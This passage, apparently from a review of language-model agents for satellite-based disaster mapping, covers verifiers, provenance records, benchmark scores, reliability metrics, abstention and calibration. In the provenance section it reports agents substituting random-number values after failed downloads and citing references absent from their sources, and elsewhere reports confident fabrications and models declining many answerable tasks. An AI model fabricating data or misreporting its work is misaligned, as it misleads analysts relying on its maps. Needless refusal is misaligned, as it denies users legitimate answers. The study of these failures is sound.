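| Verifier and prior | 23.6% | 68.1% | 31.4% |

The verifier contributed more than the prior on all three benchmarks. The prior's 1.2-point gain on Earth-Bench is only three tasks out of 248, so another run might not show it. On a second ThinkGeo measure, for answers that depend on the image itself, the full system gained more, from 24.8% to 32.6%.

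On Earth-Bench, the full system made 18% more calls to the language model and used 19% more tokens (the units of text that determine the price) than the unprotected agent. The mean time per question rose from 460 to 477 seconds. The developers also adapted two existing methods to the same agent. One, which used tools to check the finished answer, scored 66.9% but used 64% more tokens than the unprotected agent. The other, which judged each tool output against a checklist, scored 65.3% with 39% more tokens.

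*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tested agents on faulty general-purpose tools and found that 6 to 26% of the runs with a fault ended in a confident fabrication. This happened when the agent accepted faulty data when it first received it, which is another reason to check early. Using a second language model to check structured tool outputs reduced these fabrications.

RSure-Agent still misses many errors. Around seven in ten tasks with a wrong observation end in a matching wrong answer. The verifier must have approved those observations, because only accepted readings enter the memory. One likely reason is that the verifier and the agent are the same model, as in HiRS-Agent. A separate context keeps the agent's reasoning from influencing the verifier, but both would still share any weakness in reading overhead images.

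The verifier also rejects few calls. At least one reading failed verification in 569 of the 1,229 tasks, but the system rejected only 52 calls outright and otherwise requested more evidence. In 520 tasks it then accepted a reading, and 274 of those tasks still ended with a wrong answer. Some of these wrong answers came from later reasoning, which the verifier does not check.

A reading can also be correct but not cover enough data to answer the question. One task asked for the mean surface temperature of the Sahara from June to September 2018, but the files stopped in August. The verifier accepted a mean of 314.02 K because it matched the seven available images, but the reference answer was 312.02 K. The agent had noticed the missing data, but the benchmark required it to choose an option, and it chose the wrong one.

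### New regions and sensors

The prior sorts its records by task type and tool configuration, but not by region, sensor or season. A ship counter therefore gets the same score for sharp aerial photographs of a harbour as for hazy satellite images of a river delta.

A single score can badly misrepresent how well a tool works. In *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, Tsourveloudis (2026) tested five detectors that find whatever a user names in words, all trained mainly on ground-level photographs. The best reached an F1 score of 27.6%, a measure that combines the share of detections that are right with the share of objects found, and 69% of its detections were false. F1 scores also varied widely between image collections, from 53% on one to 12% on another, so an average of the two would misrepresent performance on both. Part of that gap may come from how finely each collection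 labels its objects.

A new sensor can make one task harder and another easier. *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model* (2025) tested a model on held-out images from its training sources and on images from the Kanyini satellite. On the Kanyini images, the overlap between predicted and true cloud areas fell by 46.7%, while flood mapping improved modestly. Location also matters. In *BELDE* (2026), every land-cover model trained on European images scored lower on two test sets from other regions.

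The confidence scores in the process evidence may not reveal a wrong reading. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested classifiers built on 16 image models. Mean accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% at the third of five levels of simulated cloud, and almost every model became overconfident. Withholding the least confident predictions did not solve the problem, because many wrong predictions had high confidence scores. Results on clean images also did not show which models' scores to trust under cloud. The clean and cloudy rankings had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Real cloud may affect the models differently, but a verifier that relies on these scores could be misled when the image is worst.

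The obvious fix is to split the prior by region and sensor, but the records are already sparse. Only 18 of the 88 detailed tool configurations in the current prior have enough past calls for a score. Another option is to detect unfamiliar images and ignore the prior for them, much as the system already does for configurations without a score. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) compared three open-source packages that could do this and found trade-offs between how well they detect a change and how fast they run. RSure-Agent does not include such a step, so its benefit there is unknown.

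A user could also help by pointing to one example. In *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above*, Dabaja and Celik (2026) tested SAM 3, a general-purpose segmenter, on overhead images. It performed poorly when given only the name of an object, but much better when given a box around one true instance in the same image. The box reveals part of the answer, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, an analyst who needs to find every vehicle in a large image could draw one box with little work.

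### The record behind a claim

Some wrong readings will pass any of these checks, so an analyst needs a way to trace them later. Angelidis and colleagues want every claim to come with its provenance: the scene identifiers, acquisition dates, bands, tools, parameters and intermediate masks. They consider this necessary for human oversight, because a person can check only what the system shows.

In the invented flood report from the previous sections, each item would help the analyst catch a different error. The scene identifiers and dates would show that the "before" image came from August, and the parameters would show that the agent counted 20-metre pixels as 10-metre ones. The analyst would need the mask to see that the water detector had marked a stretch of dry sand as water, because the tool, dates and settings would all be in order.

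Kuznetsov and colleagues add to the record the exact version of each dataset, the software environment, the agent's code and the log of its tool calls. They also say that no record should rely on an unstated "latest" version, because an archive may correct and reissue a scene, and the same request can then return different pixels a month later. The language model may not repeat its steps exactly, so the aim is to let someone rerun the code and tools that produced the result, without the agent.

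An agent's own account is a weak basis for such a record. During development, Kuznetsov and colleagues saw agents fill in values from a random-number generator after a download failed, and cite plausible references that appeared in none of the sources the agents had retrieved. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), an open-source research assistant, instead builds the record by observing the run, outside the agent's control. A later comparison with this record shows only whether anything has changed since the system made it.

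Angelidis and colleagues also propose a way to score provenance, which they call evidence validity:

Evidence validity = claims that the cited evidence reproduces when someone reruns it / all claims

A claim counts as reproduced if the new result falls within the tolerance the emergency service has set. If rerunning the evidence reproduces 18 of a report's 20 claims, the report's evidence validity is 90%. The score needs no language model as a judge, and it would expose figures that the agent invented or that depend on a step missing from the record.

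Some evaluations check only whether the record is complete. *GeoFaham* (2026), on agents for disaster mapping, scores whether an answer comes with machine-readable evidence, whether an evaluator can tell which data and operations produced it, and whether the output files are usable. An agent could score well on the first two even if nobody has tried to reproduce its claim.

### Reproducible but wrong

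Rerunning the vehicle measurement with the same image, segmenter and threshold would normally return 506.6 m² again. The claim would count in favour of the agent's evidence validity, although it is wrong by a factor of 15. With deterministic tools, an agent that followed DORA's expert sequences and recorded every detail could reach 100% evidence validity and still answer only 80.5% of the tasks correctly. Kuznetsov and colleagues similarly point out that faithfully rerunning a code pipeline will reproduce its bugs.

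Conversely, a correct flood area may fail to reproduce because the archive has withdrawn the original scene, or because a tool makes random choices and the service has set a very narrow tolerance. A low score is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not by itself show that the map is wrong.

Finding a misreading requires comparing the tool's output with another source, such as the original image, a different sensor or a visit to the site. Good records make this easier. Kuznetsov and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model looked for faults that researchers had planted in the methods of scientific papers. Its accuracy was 55% with the paper alone and 82% when it also had the logs and code. Logs would probably help less with a misread image. In the vehicle task, the log would show an ordinary segmenter with ordinary settings, while an analyst who laid the mask over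 the image would see the pool.

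## How often agents get the right answer

Benchmark scores reflect every way a run can fail, including the processing mistakes and misread images covered in the last two sections, missing steps and answers in the wrong format. Across the main benchmarks for remote-sensing and mapping agents, the best general-purpose model on each gets about 10% to 66% of tasks right. The range is wide partly because the benchmarks differ in difficulty, in the models tested and in what counts as correct.

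### Twelve studies side by side

*Trust Before Autonomy*, the review cited earlier for DORA's expert score, brings many of these results together. Angelidis and colleagues collected the result tables of twelve benchmark studies that peer-reviewed venues published or accepted between 2024 and 2026, and looked for patterns within each study. They did not run any agents themselves.

Accuracy is not averaged across the studies because a percentage means something different in each. Earth-Bench uses multiple-choice questions, DORA accepts a number within 20% of the reference, and ThinkGeo uses a language model to judge answers. Comparisons within one study avoid this problem because the agents faced the same tasks and the same scorer.

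Angelidis and colleagues list several limits of their work. The twelve studies are a selection from a larger literature. Three of them test new agent designs on task sets that other studies in the group also use, so the twelve are not fully independent evidence. Each correlation rests on only 8 to 13 models. The team used Claude to extract values from the papers and estimated a few from plots. Their main figures for DORA and Earth-Bench do match the tables in the original papers.

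### Finished runs and correct runs

An agent can finish all its steps and return an answer without having done the steps correctly. Geo-OLM, one of the twelve studies, reports completion and correctness separately for 2,000 requests. Its "success" rate is the share of tasks an agent completed. Its correctness rate is the share of tool calls with the right tool and arguments in the expected order.

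With GPT-4o as the language model, the success rate exceeded correctness in every agent design, by 8.5 to 54.3 percentage points. The gap was largest for Magentic, a multi-agent design that completed 79.7% of the tasks with only 25.4% of its calls correct. In a case study of 120 questions about an earthquake in Turkey, every agent with GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini had a success rate of 100%, but correctness ranged from 58% to 96%, so the success rates alone did not show how much the agents differed. The gap does not measure how many answers were wrong, because the success rate counts tasks while correctness counts calls, and a call that differs from the reference may still be valid.

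Agents also choose the right tools much more often than they give the right final answer. *ThinkGeo* (2025) contains 436 tasks on optical images and 50 on radar images. According to Angelidis and colleagues, GPT-4o picked the right tool in 67.7% of the steps on the optical tasks but gave the right final answer on only 9.8% of those tasks. On the radar tasks, all eight models scored either 2.78% or 5.56%, which would match one or two correct answers out of 36. In OpenEarthAgent, a benchmark with 1,169 test tasks, the commercial models selected mapping tools with F1 scores of 86.5 to 95.8% but answered only 35 to 44% of the questions correctly.

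GISAgentBench is a more direct test because it checks the file the agent produces. In one task, the agent has to draw a 400-metre zone around each census tract in New York and calculate how much of it is parkland. A program compares the agent's table with a reference table and allows only small numerical differences. Pothuri and colleagues gave every model the same 128 functions and confirmed that these were enough to solve each task. The reference solutions take 11.7 function calls on average and 43 at most.

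The best of the six models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 32.7% of the tasks, although about 97% of its tool calls ran without an error message. The six models carried out 68 to 83% of the required operations but fully solved only 12 to 33% of the tasks. A table of parkland shares, for example, needs every operation, so an agent that completes four fifths of them usually gets no credit.

Letting an agent repair its own failures produces more finished runs, but the answers are no more likely to be right. On a set of 408 yes/no questions that agents answer by writing code, two rounds of self-correction raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's correct answers from 40.0% to 64.5% of the questions and its wrong answers from 15.7% to 26.0%. Of the answers it gave, 72% were right before self-correction and 71% after.

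Choosing the right tools still matters. On GISAgentBench and Earth-Bench, the models that followed the reference steps more closely also solved more tasks. The link was weaker on ThinkGeo, where the correlation between tool choice and final answers was 0.40. With only 11 models, that correlation could be due to chance.

### Disaster tasks with an expert for comparison

DORA makes it possible to compare an agent with an expert who had the same tools. Its 515 tasks come from 45 real disasters of ten types (Wang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026, *Can LLM Agents Respond to Disasters?*). In one task, the agent must count the intact hospitals within 800 metres of the Beirut port explosion, and the correct answer is five. The agent receives an optical image from before the explosion, a radar image from after it and a file of named places, and has to choose from 108 tools.

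The best of the 13 models, Gemini 3.0 Flash, scored 53.7%, compared with 80.5% for the expert sequences. It scored 18.6% when it saw the images but had no tools. With tools, it scored 59.2% on tasks with only optical images, 34.1% when radar was added, and 27.9% when the task also needed map layers such as roads or hospitals. On tasks that combined multispectral images with elevation and slope, it scored 17.3%, the same as six other models. All seven may have solved the same few easy tasks.

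Longer tasks widened the gap between the agents and the expert:

| Tool calls in the expert sequence | Tasks | Expert's lead over the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 109 | 7 points |
| 4–5 | 150 | 22 points |
| 6–7 | 92 | 19 points |
| 8–10 | 94 | 34 points |
| 11 or more | 70 | 56 points |

Wang and colleagues attribute the trend to errors that build up over the steps of a task. If each step had an independent 95% chance of being right, a three-step task would succeed 86% of the time and an eleven-step task only 57%. Other benchmarks show the same decline. In GeoLLM-Engine, success fell from 100% with one tool to between 32% and 70% with ten, depending on how the developers prompted the agent.

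In DORA, the gap between the agents and the expert sequences widened on longer tasks largely because the expert sequences did better. On simple damage assessments, which take 3.35 calls on average, the expert sequences scored 71.3% and Gemini scored 54.2%. On full situation reports, which take about 12 calls, the expert sequences scored 93.5% and Gemini scored 45.3%. The gap grew by about 31 points, of which 22 came from the expert sequences' improvement and 9 from Gemini's decline. One possible reason for the improvement is that a simple assessment often depends on a single reading, so one detector mistake makes the whole answer wrong, while a report contains many items and can earn partial credit.

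The variety of steps also seems to matter more than their number. Tasks that follow a flood through several dates are long but repeat the same few steps for each date, and most models scored better on them than on the reports.

### Right tools, wrong inputs

Wang and colleagues tested whether agents fail because they don't know which tools to use. They gave three models the names of the correct tools in the correct order and left the rest to the agent. The share of the expert sequence that the agents matched before their first deviation rose by 26 to 29 points. Final accuracy rose by only 1.1 to 4.4 points, and all three models remained at least 24 points below the expert score.

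An agent given a list of tools still has to make most of the decisions. Suppose the task is to find intact buildings within 100 metres of a lava flow. From the list, the agent would know to outline the lava and the buildings, draw a zone around something and find where two layers overlap. It would still have to put the zone around the right outline and keep only the buildings coded as "intact". If it passed all the buildings to the last step, every tool would run normally but the count would be too high.

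Mistakes of this kind were the most common in DORA:

| Type of failure | Share of errors | Most frequent example |
|---|---|---|
| Combining the steps | 56.3% | Giving a tool the wrong earlier result, such as the wrong mask (38.5%) |
| Interpreting damage categories | 20.3% | Using category codes that an earlier tool had changed (14.3%) |
| Matching the operation to the data | 14.8% | Treating a question about outlines as one about pixels (9.1%) |

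The remaining 9% or so fell outside these groups. Missing tools for overlaps and distances, which belong to the first group, made up 12.8% of errors.

Earth-Bench included a similar test. Feng and colleagues wrote each of its 248 questions in two versions, one that gives only the goal and one that also describes the steps. With the steps, all 13 models used more of the necessary tools, but six of them did not answer more questions correctly. The accuracy of GPT-5, the best model, fell from 66% to 62%.

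Parameter accuracy, the share of the expert's steps in which a model matched both the tool and its arguments, never exceeded 31.4% for any model in either version. GPT-5 answered 66% of the questions correctly with a parameter accuracy of only 26%. Some of its other steps may have been valid alternatives. The multiple-choice format also helps, as language models with no tools answered about 37% correctly. LLaMA-4 had a parameter accuracy of 1.3% but answered 44.9% of the questions correctly, slightly more than GPT-4o, which had a parameter accuracy of 26.6%.

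Angelidis and colleagues conclude from such results that agents plan fairly well and mainly struggle to connect the plan to the data. Results from GISAgentBench seem to contradict this. Pothuri and colleagues sorted 1,381 wrong runs by cause, allowing more than one cause per run, and found that 28.3% lacked a required operation, 18.4% had operations in the wrong order, and only 7.8% had a faulty parameter or formula.

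The disagreement comes partly from how errors are labelled. Giving a tool the wrong mask is both an argument error and an error in how the steps fit together, and Wang and colleagues count it as the second. GISAgentBench may also miss some argument errors. In 14.1% of its wrong runs, the agent performed every required operation in a valid order but still got the wrong result, and the tool names do not show why. A wrong distance or file would produce this pattern. GISAgentBench's tasks are also longer than DORA's, so an agent has more chances to leave something out. Fixing only the planning or only the arguments would probably leave many of the failures.

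### Running the same task again

A single score does not show whether an agent would succeed on the same task tomorrow. Angelidis and colleagues propose measuring this with pass^k, the probability that k independent runs of the same task are all correct. If an agent has run a task n times and c of the runs were correct, the estimate is:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Suppose an agent gets a flood map right in 4 of 5 runs, which is an accuracy of 80%. There are 10 ways to choose three of the five runs, and 4 of them leave out the failed one:

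pass^3 = C(4, 3) / C(5, 3) = 4 / 10 = 40%

Five runs provide only an estimate of the agent's true success rate, and cubing an estimate gives a result that is too high on average. The formula corrects for this. Cubing 0.8 would give 51%, which would be correct if the true rate were known to be 80%.

A benchmark calculates pass^k for each task and averages the results. Two agents with the same accuracy can therefore have very different pass^k scores. An agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest has a pass^3 of 80%, while one that solves each task in four out of five runs has a pass^3 of 40%. An emergency service could use the first agent by learning which tasks not to give it, but would have to check every map the second one made.

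Only one of the twelve studies, GeoNatureAgent, repeated its runs, testing nine models on 93 tasks three times each. The reported spread in accuracy averaged ±2.4 points and reached ±4.3 for one model. In two of the eight pairs of models ranked next to each other, the models differed by less than this spread. Overall accuracy can also hide instability, because an agent could score 60% in all three runs but fail different tasks each time.

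This makes small differences elsewhere hard to interpret. The six best models in DORA are within 2.6 points of each other, and each ran once. Pothuri and colleagues also ran each model once, using the setting that makes its output most predictable, but they warn that hosted models may still vary between runs.

Repeating a task with the same images tests only part of reliability. Angelidis and colleagues also want an agent to stay accurate in smoke and when the region, sensor or season changes. They recommend testing on disasters that the developers have held back entirely, because new images of a familiar disaster are an easier test.

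### How the scorer changes the score

With its 20% tolerance, DORA would accept any area from 8 to 12 km² for the invented flood of 10 km². It would reject all the wrong areas in the earlier example, including the 7.9 km² that resulted when three mistakes partly cancelled. DORA's test for shapes is looser. An outline passes if its overlap with the reference is at least half of the total area the two cover together. An outline of exactly the right size could therefore miss a third of the flood, cover the same amount of dry land instead, and still count as correct. A rescue team choosing which streets to search might need a more accurate outline.

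GISAgentBench scores depend heavily on how strictly the output is graded. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 32.7% of the tasks under the strict rule, but scored 0.66 out of 1 on a second measure that gives credit for closeness. Agents often returned most of the right rows and values, but one wrong column was enough to fail the file.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TerraBench*, also use both kinds of score. Their 403 tasks combine satellite images with weather data, maps and simulators, and many take 50 to 60 steps. For a true value y, the allowed error λ is the largest of a fixed amount, a percentage of the true value and a minimum f:

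λ = max(τ_abs, τ_rel |y|, f)

The strict score is 1 if the error is at most λ and 0 otherwise. The lenient score halves for each additional λ of error. If λ were 1 km² for the 10 km² flood, an answer of 12 km² would score 0 on the strict measure and 0.5 on the lenient one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model, scored 22.9% on the strict measure and 28.4% on the lenient one. The small difference suggests that most of its wrong answers were far off, unlike many of those in GISAgentBench.

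Four of the twelve studies in the review use a language model somewhere in their scoring. In OpenEarthAgent, switching to a more lenient judge model raised one model's score by about 15 points and the weaker models' scores by 2 to 6. The ranking stayed the same, but the differences between models grew. In GeoBenchX, the judge models agreed with human scorers on 88 to 96% of a 50-task sample. That is good enough to tell a strong agent from a weak one, but not to rank two similar agents.

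Even with exact scoring rules, an agent's score can depend on more than the quality of its analysis. TerraBench requires answers in a fixed machine-readable format, and in 85.1% of the tasks Gemini 2.5 Flash failed, its answer was missing or badly formatted. Scores also depend on how fully the instructions describe the agent's tools. One OpenEarthAgent model scored 45.3% with full descriptions and 8.4% with minimal ones.

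The highest scores of general-purpose models, next to the rule behind each one, are:

| Benchmark | Best general model | Score | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth-Bench | GPT-5 | 66.0% | The right multiple-choice option |
| DORA | Gemini 3.0 Flash | 53.7% | A number within 20%, or an outline with enough overlap |
| OpenEarthAgent | GPT-5 | 43.9% | A language model's verdict, with 10% tolerance for numbers |
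| GISAgentBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.7% | A complete file within small tolerances |
| TerraBench | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.9% | Values within a tolerance set for each one |
| ThinkGeo, optical tasks | GPT-4o | 9.8% | A language model's verdict |

Some of the failures may be due to problems in the benchmark. Pothuri and colleagues found that 13.8% of the wrong runs in GISAgentBench came from tasks that every model failed in the same way, which they take as a sign of problems with the tasks.

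### Newer models and better agents

All the models in the table are older than the best ones available at the end of 2026, so the scores probably understate what current models can do. Results can change quickly. On TerraBench, GPT-5.4 got 9.8% of the values within tolerance and its successor GPT-5.5 got 21.0%, with the same tools and tasks. GPT-5.5 also chose the right tools more often, but its score for correct arguments was lower, at 39.7% compared with 54.1% for GPT-5.4.

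*GeoDisaster* (2026), a benchmark for disaster analysis, reports a higher score for the same model. GPT-5.5 answered 62.0% of its questions correctly, but its tool calls matched the reference only 20.9% of the time. *GeoDisaster* infers that many of the correct answers did not come from a valid sequence of steps. If so, the agent might fail on a similar question where the same shortcut does not work.

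Their own system, which uses several agents that are each trained on examples of their role, reached 82.4% and matched over 98% of the reference tools. This is the best result on disaster tasks so far, but the system may do worse with tools it did not train on. CangLing-KnowFlow, for example, did far worse on ThinkGeo than on its developers' benchmark.

A better agent design can help as much as a newer model. Xiao and colleagues raised DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy on Earth-Bench from 52.2% to 77.1% with GeoForge, which reuses workflows and lessons from earlier tasks. The stronger GPT-5 reached only 66% in the original agent. Parameter accuracy remained between 22% and 34% for all five models they tested. Redesign helped much less on DORA, where Wang and colleagues tried three other designs with one model. The best, which writes a plan before it starts, added 3.2 points and took more than twice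 as long.

*GeoFaham*, from November 2026, compares its developers' specialised system with general coding agents on 40 tasks based on 17 disaster records. The system's largest advantages were in choosing the right data and reasoning about place and time, which suggests that a specialised design helps most with those steps. Its advantage in writing correct code was smaller. General coding agents can already write much of the software for a flood map, but they may still use it on the wrong images.

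Claude Fable 5 is the most recent model in any of these studies. Pothuri and colleagues chose not to test it and instead used it to write the reference solutions for GISAgentBench, giving it direct access to the data and letting it check its work in Python. Three experts then traced the solutions step by step and found errors that the automatic checks had missed. For example, one solution calculated slope from elevation data whose coordinates were still in degrees of latitude and longitude.

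## Questions the data cannot answer

Sometimes an agent finds the right archive, picks suitable tools and sets every parameter correctly, but still lacks the data to answer the user's question. It should then abstain, which means declining to answer because the data are insufficient.

Angelidis and colleagues list physical reasons why this happens in Earth observation. The requests below are invented examples of each.

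| Reason | Request | Why there is no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud or smoke | "How much of the town is under water today?" | The only image since the rain is optical, and cloud covers the town |
| No image since the event | "Did this morning's earthquake bring down the bridge?" | The newest image is from yesterday |
| Object smaller than a pixel | "How many cars are stuck on the motorway?" | A car fills about 8% of a 10-metre pixel |
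| Wrong sensor | "How hot did these roofs get on Tuesday?" | The agent has only Sentinel-2 images, and Sentinel-2 has no thermal band |
| Stale data | "How many people are in the camp tonight?" | The population grid is older than the camp |
| Ill-defined class | "How much degraded forest does this district have?" | The map shows tree-cover loss and has no class for degradation |

Most of these requests would still produce an output. A car detector returns zero on 10-metre pixels, and the user may take that for an empty road. If the agent compares the two newest images of the bridge, it finds no change, because both predate the earthquake. A useful refusal has to give the reason, because the remedy depends on it. Radar may show the flood through the cloud, and the next satellite pass may show the bridge, but no processing will make cars visible in 10-metre pixels.

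### Do agents decline?

Three of the twelve benchmark studies that Angelidis and colleagues reviewed include unanswerable tasks. In *GeoBenchX*, Krechetova and Kochedykov (2025) gave language models mapping tools and a tool for rejecting tasks. In the version that Angelidis and colleagues analysed, 123 tasks are solvable with the available tools and datasets and 79 are not. Claude Sonnet 4 solved the most solvable tasks but rejected only 17% of the unsolvable ones. OpenAI's o4-mini rejected 90% of the unsolvable tasks, but Angelidis and colleagues estimated from its total number of rejections that it also rejected about 23% of the solvable ones.

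*GeoNatureAgent Benchmark* (Diaz-Ireland, Prieto-Herráez and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on environmental data for Spain and Portugal. Some of its 93 tasks concern a municipality or an indicator that does not exist, or require statistics from a layer that the agent can display but not measure. In *MapEval* (Dihan, Hassan and colleagues, 2025), agents used map services to respond to 300 questions, 20 of which were unanswerable. One of these was which road to take between two districts of Warsaw to avoid flooding in heavy rain.

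| Benchmark | Most accurate model | Model that declined most unanswerable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GeoBenchX | Claude Sonnet 4: 55% accuracy, declined 17% | o4-mini: 51% accuracy, declined 90% |
| GeoNatureAgent | Claude Sonnet 4: 61% accuracy, declined 50% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 48% accuracy, declined 72% |
| MapEval | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 64% accuracy, declined 55% | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 43% accuracy, declined 65% |

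The last two rows are based on very few tasks. Each MapEval question counts for five percentage points, and GeoNatureAgent's rates are all close to multiples of 1/18, which is what six tasks run three times would give. Scoring is also a problem. When Dihan and colleagues gave Claude the map information and let it answer MapEval's unanswerable questions in its own words, a language model judge marked 55% of the answers correct, while a manual check found about 80% correct.

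How readily a model declines also depends on the setting. In OpenAI's hallucination tests, which restricted tools such as web browsing, Claude models refused up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less and hallucinated more. This is nearly the reverse of the GeoBenchX result.

Most of the unanswerable tasks in these benchmarks can't be answered because a dataset or tool is missing or the place doesn't exist. *EarthRecord* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models four decades of raw satellite data and 238 questions about how the land had changed. Twelve of those questions can't be answered because they cover periods with too few clear images to support a conclusion. Each model attempted every question three times and could always answer "insufficient evidence".

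Ten of the twelve models declined in at least 30 of the 36 runs on questions the data could not answer. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol declined in 35, and they declined in fewer than 5% of runs on answerable questions about what was on the ground, such as forest loss or burn scars. Gemini 3 Flash declined in only 5. GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra declined in all 36, but they also declined in 30 to 43% of the runs on those answerable questions.

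The newer models are clearly better at this than the GeoBenchX results suggest. The test was also fairly easy, since the models had an explicit option to decline and could discover the shortage by counting clear images. The test does not show whether the models would notice that an object is smaller than a pixel or that a class has no definition.

### What the rank correlations show

Angelidis and colleagues checked whether more accurate models also decline more reliably. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank the models in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was −0.25 for the eight models in GeoBenchX, 0.33 for the nine in GeoNatureAgent and 0.50 for the eleven in MapEval. None of these correlations differs significantly from zero.

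Accuracy and abstention could still be related, because so few models cannot rule it out. With eight models, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.74 to be significant at the 5% level. A standard approximation puts the 95% confidence interval for GeoBenchX at roughly −0.8 to 0.55, which allows for either a strong trade-off or a moderate positive link. Leaving out o4-mini alone changes the correlation from −0.25 to −0.63. Several of the models also come from the same developer, so they are not independent cases.

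In GeoBenchX, Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini were four points apart on solvable tasks but 73 points apart on unsolvable ones. In GeoNatureAgent, Gemma-3-27B had the lowest accuracy, at 16%, yet it handled as many impossible requests correctly as the most accurate model. Anyone choosing a model for its accuracy would have to separately test whether it declines impossible tasks.

### Retrying after a failure

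UnivEARTH is the set of 408 yes/no questions mentioned in the previous section. Agents answer them by writing code for Google Earth Engine, an online archive of satellite data. With two rounds of self-correction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered many more of the questions, but its precision, the share of its answers that were right, stayed at about 0.71.

The agent had answered about 56% of the questions before the retries and about 91% after them. The error rate was 30% among the added answers, close to the 28% among its first answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the same pattern, with precision steady at about 0.73 for GPT-5 and 0.79 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

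For some users that is an improvement, because they get many more answers of the same quality. But users know to look elsewhere when a run fails, and they may not when it finishes with a wrong answer. The retries cut the share of questions that ended without a valid answer from 44% to about 10%, and more of the errors then looked like ordinary answers. Self-correction helped the agent finish more often but did not make it better at judging whether the result was right.

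Every question in UnivEARTH has an answer, so the experiment doesn't show how retries affect requests that should end in a refusal. Retrying until the code returns a value could be harmful for those requests. If a search finds no image taken after an earthquake, for example, the agent can widen the dates until it finds one taken before. To prevent this, a developer would need to make "no suitable data" a valid way for the run to end.

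Newer models can score well on UnivEARTH without satellite data. In *Google Earth AI Geospatial Reasoning Agent*, Slonim, Slobodkin and colleagues (2026) ran a 140-question version, and every setup scored above 85, including a language model with no access to Earth Engine. They conclude that models answer directly from published text without analysing any data. This matters for abstention because a model that relies on such knowledge can give an answer without revealing that imagery is missing. In one *EarthRecord* test without satellite data, GPT-6 Sol answered that a forest in northern Argentina had become less green, reasoning that land clearing is common in the region. With the data, it correctly found no significant trend.

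### Confidence, risk and coverage

An agent can attach a confidence to each answer, and a user can ignore the answers below some level. This works best if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure sorts N answers into bands by confidence and averages the gaps:

Calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

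Here n_b is the number of answers in band b. Suppose an agent gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 85 are right, and another 100 at 60%, of which 80 are right. The gaps are 5 and 20 points, so the calibration error is 12.5 points.

None of the twelve studies in the review measured calibration, but Zhang and colleagues asked the models to report their confidence in every answer. Gemini 3 Flash reported at least 0.9 for 89% of its answers, but only 85% of those were right. Opus 5.5 was underconfident in the 37% of its answers for which it reported less than 0.7, since 79% of those were right.

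Even badly calibrated confidence is useful if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 84% of the time for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 67% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 50% by chance. Gemini's accuracy was 26 points lower on questions that required mapping a change from the images than on questions whose answers it could compute directly from the data, but its average confidence was only 3 points lower.

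Two quantities describe what a user gains and loses when an agent declines:

- Coverage = requests answered / all requests
- Selective risk = wrong answers / requests answered

In GeoBenchX, o4-mini rejected about 99 of the 202 tasks and answered about 103, a coverage of 51%. About 63 of those answers were right, so its selective risk, the share of its answers that were wrong, was 39%. The number of solvable tasks that Claude Sonnet 4 rejected is unknown. If it rejected none, its coverage was 94% and its risk was 64%. If it rejected every solvable task that it failed to solve, its coverage was 66% and its risk was 49%. In both cases, its risk was higher than o4-mini's.

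o4-mini solved about five fewer tasks than Sonnet 4 but also answered about 58 fewer unsolvable ones. That is a good tradeoff when 39% of the tasks are unsolvable, as in GeoBenchX. If only 50 of every 1,000 requests were unsolvable, o4-mini would give about 38 fewer right answers and about 37 fewer false ones. The value of a cautious model therefore depends on how often users make unsolvable requests, which a service could estimate from its past requests.

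A service can set this trade-off by choosing a confidence threshold. The figures below compare accepting every answer with accepting only those given with a confidence of at least 0.9. They are calculated from the rates that Zhang and colleagues report for the 226 answerable questions.

| Model | Every answer | Confidence of 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90% coverage, 7% risk | 49% coverage, 2% risk |
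| GPT-6 Sol | 99% coverage, 10% risk | 41% coverage, 4% risk |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 85% coverage, 8% risk | 31% coverage, 0.5% risk |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% coverage, 19% risk | 89% coverage, 15% risk |

The threshold removes most of the three GPT models' errors, but it also discards 45% to 64% of their answers. It has little effect on Gemini, whose confidence is almost always high.

### Putting bounds on a flood map

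An agent can sometimes give a set of possible answers instead of a single number or no answer. Angelidis and colleagues suggest using conformal prediction, which turns a model's scores into a set with a known chance of containing the truth. For a flood, the set is a mask of every pixel that might be under water.

1. An emergency service collects nine past floods with expert maps of their true extent, none of which the water detector saw in training. The detector gives every pixel in them a score between 0 and 1.
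2. For each flood, the service finds the highest cut-off at which the mask still contains every truly flooded pixel. The nine cut-offs are 0.45, 0.42, 0.38, 0.35, 0.31, 0.29, 0.27, 0.22 and 0.12.
3. It keeps the lowest, 0.12.
4. When a new flood comes, the agent marks every pixel with a score of at least 0.12 as possibly flooded.

The new flood has a cut-off of its own, which nobody knows yet. If this flood is like the other nine, its cut-off is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. The mask misses flooded pixels only if the new cut-off is the lowest of the ten, so it has at least a 90% chance of containing the whole flood. In general, with n past floods and an accepted failure rate α, the service keeps the k-th lowest cut-off:

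k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋

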